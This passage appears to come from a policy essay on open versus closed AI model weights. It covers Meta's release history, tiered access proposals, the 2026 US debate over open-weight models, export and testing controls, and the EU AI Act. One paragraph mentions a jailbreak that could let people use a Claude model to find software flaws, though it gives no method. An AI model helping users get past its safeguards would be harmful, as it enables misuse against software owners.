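Meta stayed open for longer, releasing its Llama models with open weights up to Llama 4 in April 2025. That July its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Meta launched Llama's successor, Muse Spark, in April 2026 and kept the weights private. By July it was selling access to version 1.1 through its first paid interface for programmers, according to a headline in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 model family and Work tool*. In August Meta released another model, Muse Glimmer, with open weights, the same newspaper reported.

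OpenAI and Meta started from different policies, but both now decide model by model what to give away. OpenAI's choices fit Mladenovic and colleagues' prediction that leaders stay closed. Meta's fit it less well, since Meta kept Muse Spark closed without having taken the lead. A plausible reason is revenue from selling access, which the model behind the prediction doesn't include.

Both histories suggest that openness is likely to last only while it suits the developer. A government, customer or rival that relies on future open releases is relying on the developer's incentives staying the same.

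### Sharing some things and not others

A developer can also be open about part of its work at every stage. Phoenix and Treder's restricted nanofactory would have had a closed core but widely shared product designs. An AI developer can share its safety methods, plans, test results, code or weights separately, and sharing each has different effects.

| What the developer shares | Effect on speed | Effect on spread | Effect on outside oversight |
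|---|---|---|---|
| Safety methods | Small, unless they also make AI more capable | Small | Outsiders can test and improve the methods |
| Goals, plans and governance | Little direct effect, and perhaps less pressure to rush | Small | Outsiders can compare conduct with promises |
| Capabilities | Could intensify a close race | Gives rivals little technical help | Governments can see when to act |
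| Code and research findings | Speeds up followers most | Helps those who own enough chips | Outsiders can study the method, but not the finished model |
| Weights | Saves followers an expensive training run | Many can use the model, but few can train a better one | Outsiders can test the model, but nobody can supervise its users |

Bostrom considers openness about safety methods "unambiguously good", provided that it doesn't reveal too much else. That may be difficult, since safety work can be hard to distinguish from other AI research. He also welcomes openness about goals and governance, which should gain support for projects whose aims appeal to many people.

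He thinks openness about capabilities gives society time to prepare, but in some models it makes a race more dangerous. It might also lead a government to take over the leading project, since officials could see when they needed to step in. Publishing code would make this harder, because the work would already have spread to many countries. If a developer published its test results but kept its code secret, the takeoff could therefore end up under state control.

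Developers can limit this problem by choosing who sees what. Anthropic let METR examine its internal data, which gave one outside organisation much better information than the public had and helped rivals less than publishing the data would have. Everyone else has to trust METR's judgement and Anthropic's choice of what to show it.

An evaluator can test a closed model if the developer cooperates, so oversight doesn't require the developer to publish the things that spread a takeoff most. Open weights let an evaluator test a model without that cooperation, which matters most when the developer has something to hide. But tests that depend on open weights happen after the release, too late for a bad result to prevent it.

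### Deciding model by model

*Beyond the Binary*, a July 2025 paper by Özcan and colleagues, proposes making each release depend on evidence of safety. It describes four unnumbered tiers of access.

| Access | What people receive | Which models it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Open download | Anyone can have the weights | Most models, if a credible assessment finds the risk low |
| Verified download | Approved researchers can have the weights if they keep them secure | Models above a risk threshold that offer clear scientific benefits |
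| Sandbox | Researchers use the model in an isolated system and never receive the weights | Models that people can study usefully without a download |
| No release | Nobody outside receives access | Models with no safe form of release |

A model's place depends on what it could help people do in specific situations, such as make a dangerous pathogen or attack a power grid. Özcan and colleagues want national AI safety institutes and specialists in each danger to set the thresholds. A developer could then present a *safety case*, a structured argument that supports precise claims about the model's safety with evidence. Verified downloads have a precedent in biomedical databases such as the UK Biobank, which checks researchers before giving them people's medical data.

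It would be difficult to agree on the thresholds. Özcan and colleagues compare two 2025 reports on AI and biological weapons. The US National Academies concentrated on specialised design software and found that it could not yet create a pandemic pathogen by itself. The research organisation RAND examined general language models and warned that they were quickly approaching expert performance in biology. Both organisations found that making a weapon still took considerable expertise, but readers of the two reports could draw different conclusions about how urgently to restrict a model.

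Verified downloads have failed at least once, when the first Llama leaked. Medical data can leak too, but a leaked model can also do work for whoever obtains it. The sandbox is safer in this respect because the weights stay with the developer, but it costs more to run, and researchers can't examine or change the model as freely.

Developers can't move a model to a stricter tier after they publish it, so an assessment must cover what users could later turn the model into. OpenAI tried to do this with gpt-oss. Better software around an old model can make it more capable, and a user can fine-tune it with data that didn't exist at its release. Özcan and colleagues hope that researchers will find safeguards that survive such changes, for example by making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge. They describe current methods as early-stage and note that even well-meaning users can weaken a model's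 safety training by accident.

This scheme reverses the order Bostrom considers. A model starts with restricted access and opens when the evidence supports it, as in a defender-first window. The developer keeps its options, but this order also has a credibility problem, because the public has to trust the developer to open the model later. If an independent body set the thresholds for opening the model in advance, the public could hold the developer to them.

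For now, companies decide for themselves what precautions to take. In May 2025 Anthropic took extra precautions with Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model might help people make weapons. That month DeepSeek published an updated R1, which Özcan and colleagues say scored higher than Opus 4 on a general index. General scores don't measure whether a model can help people make weapons, so the higher score doesn't prove that R1 was as dangerous, but no common standard required anyone to check whether it was.

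### The American argument over open weights

This question became urgent for the US government in the summer of 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to the best American models at a much lower price. AI Central's *Cui Bono* reports that the White House accused a Chinese start-up of stealing capabilities from an American laboratory, and that a sanctions bill advanced in Congress. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the Trump administration was considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories it suspected of distillation.

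On 24 July, 25 organisations replied with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They compared open weights with the open-source software that now supports most of the internet, and asked the government not to impose "premature restrictions". They accepted that using distillation to copy closed models unlawfully was a legitimate concern, but wanted narrow legal and commercial remedies instead of broad limits on the technique. The letter did not mention China, but it appeared four days after reports of a renewed push to ban Chinese models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*.

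Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft were among the first to sign. Google and OpenAI joined within days, leaving Anthropic as the only leading American developer that had declined, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). By 2 August the list had grown to 235 signatories, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Signing did not commit anyone to release anything, so OpenAI and Google could defend other companies' freedom to publish weights while keeping their own best models closed.

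In reply, Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban, and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities were "a public good". He proposed three other measures:

- **Chips.** The United States should stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to Chinese AI companies, and should act against smuggling.
- **Distillation.** It should stop industrial-scale copying from closed models. Amodei thinks this copying can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of American ones, but not past them, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic, Nvidia and Big AI*.
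- **Testing.** All sufficiently capable models should undergo mandatory safety tests, whether open or closed, as The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei says the company has never called for banning open-weight* (2026) reports.

AI Central points out that the first two measures would protect Anthropic's business as well as the American lead. Mandatory testing would also affect Anthropic, but it could be harder on open developers. A closed company that fails a test can add filters to its service or restrict who uses it. An open developer has to make the model itself safe before release, but determined users can remove current safeguards.

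### What governments can already control

In 2026 the US government showed how quickly it could restrict a closed model. The Commerce Department learned of a *jailbreak*, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards, that might let people use Claude Fable 5 to find software flaws. The government barred foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's staff, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended both models worldwide to comply, according to the Hindustan Times.

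The U.S. government also delayed a closed release, OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Under government pressure, OpenAI at first limited the model to selected partners. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 launches Thursday after a delay forced by the U.S. government* reports that the Commerce Department approved the public launch after CAISI, its centre for testing AI, ran more tests. In July there were still no binding standards for such releases, although a presidential order had called for them.

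CAISI also tested GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model, but by then the weights were public and the US government couldn't have recalled them. This is a reason for people who worry about misuse to prefer closed models. But the suspension of Fable 5 gives businesses in other countries a reason to prefer open ones, since a foreign government can't switch off a model that runs on their own computers.

The European Union's AI Act applies to general-purpose models on the European market wherever their developers are based. It exempts developers of free and open-source models from some paperwork, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The exemption ends if a model poses "systemic risk". The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents, even if the weights are public.

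The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. By Epoch AI's estimates, Kimi K2.5 used a little over half of that and GPT-5 more than six times as much. An open model can therefore be within months of the leaders and still fall below this threshold, although the European Commission can still designate such a model as a systemic risk. Özcan and colleagues warn against a system in which closed models face rigorous scrutiny while equally capable open ones receive very little. Because developers can't easily monitor open models after release, a voluntary code that accompanies the Act puts more emphasis on safeguards and documentation before release.

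### Can one country close what others keep open?

The answer depends on what a country or company wants closure to achieve. A leader can protect part of its lead by keeping its own discoveries secret, even if every follower is completely open. In the simplified version of Gan's model, halving the rate at which a follower learns from the leader let the leader pause for almost three months longer.

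Keeping a capability from the public is much harder, because the public gets it as soon as any one developer releases it. Suppose three developers could publish equally capable models in March, June and December. If only the first withholds its model, the public waits until June. If only the second does, the public still gets the capability in March. The public waits past December only if all three withhold their models.

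Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open models, so if only American companies withheld their weights, this would delay access to those capabilities only until a Chinese company released them. Banning American use of Chinese models would do even less to prevent misuse. Amodei argues that such a ban would protect American AI companies from competition without stopping bad actors, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses (quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance*). Criminals would ignore the ban, and people in other countries could still download the weights.

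Chip controls, by contrast, can delay the training of a model that nobody has published yet. Amodei expects them to keep China behind the United States, since China can make only a limited number of advanced chips itself. But a country that is behind can still publish models capable enough to be dangerous, as GLM-5.3 shows for hacking. Controls could postpone the next such release and might also encourage China to build up its own chip industry.

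China's government could restrict open development more than the US government can, because the leading open developers are under its authority. Özcan and colleagues mention doubts about whether it will keep allowing them to release their best models. If it stopped them, the public would depend on the next-best open models, from companies such as Nvidia, Meta and the French developer Mistral, and open models would probably fall further behind the best closed ones. Everyone would still have the weights Chinese companies had already published.
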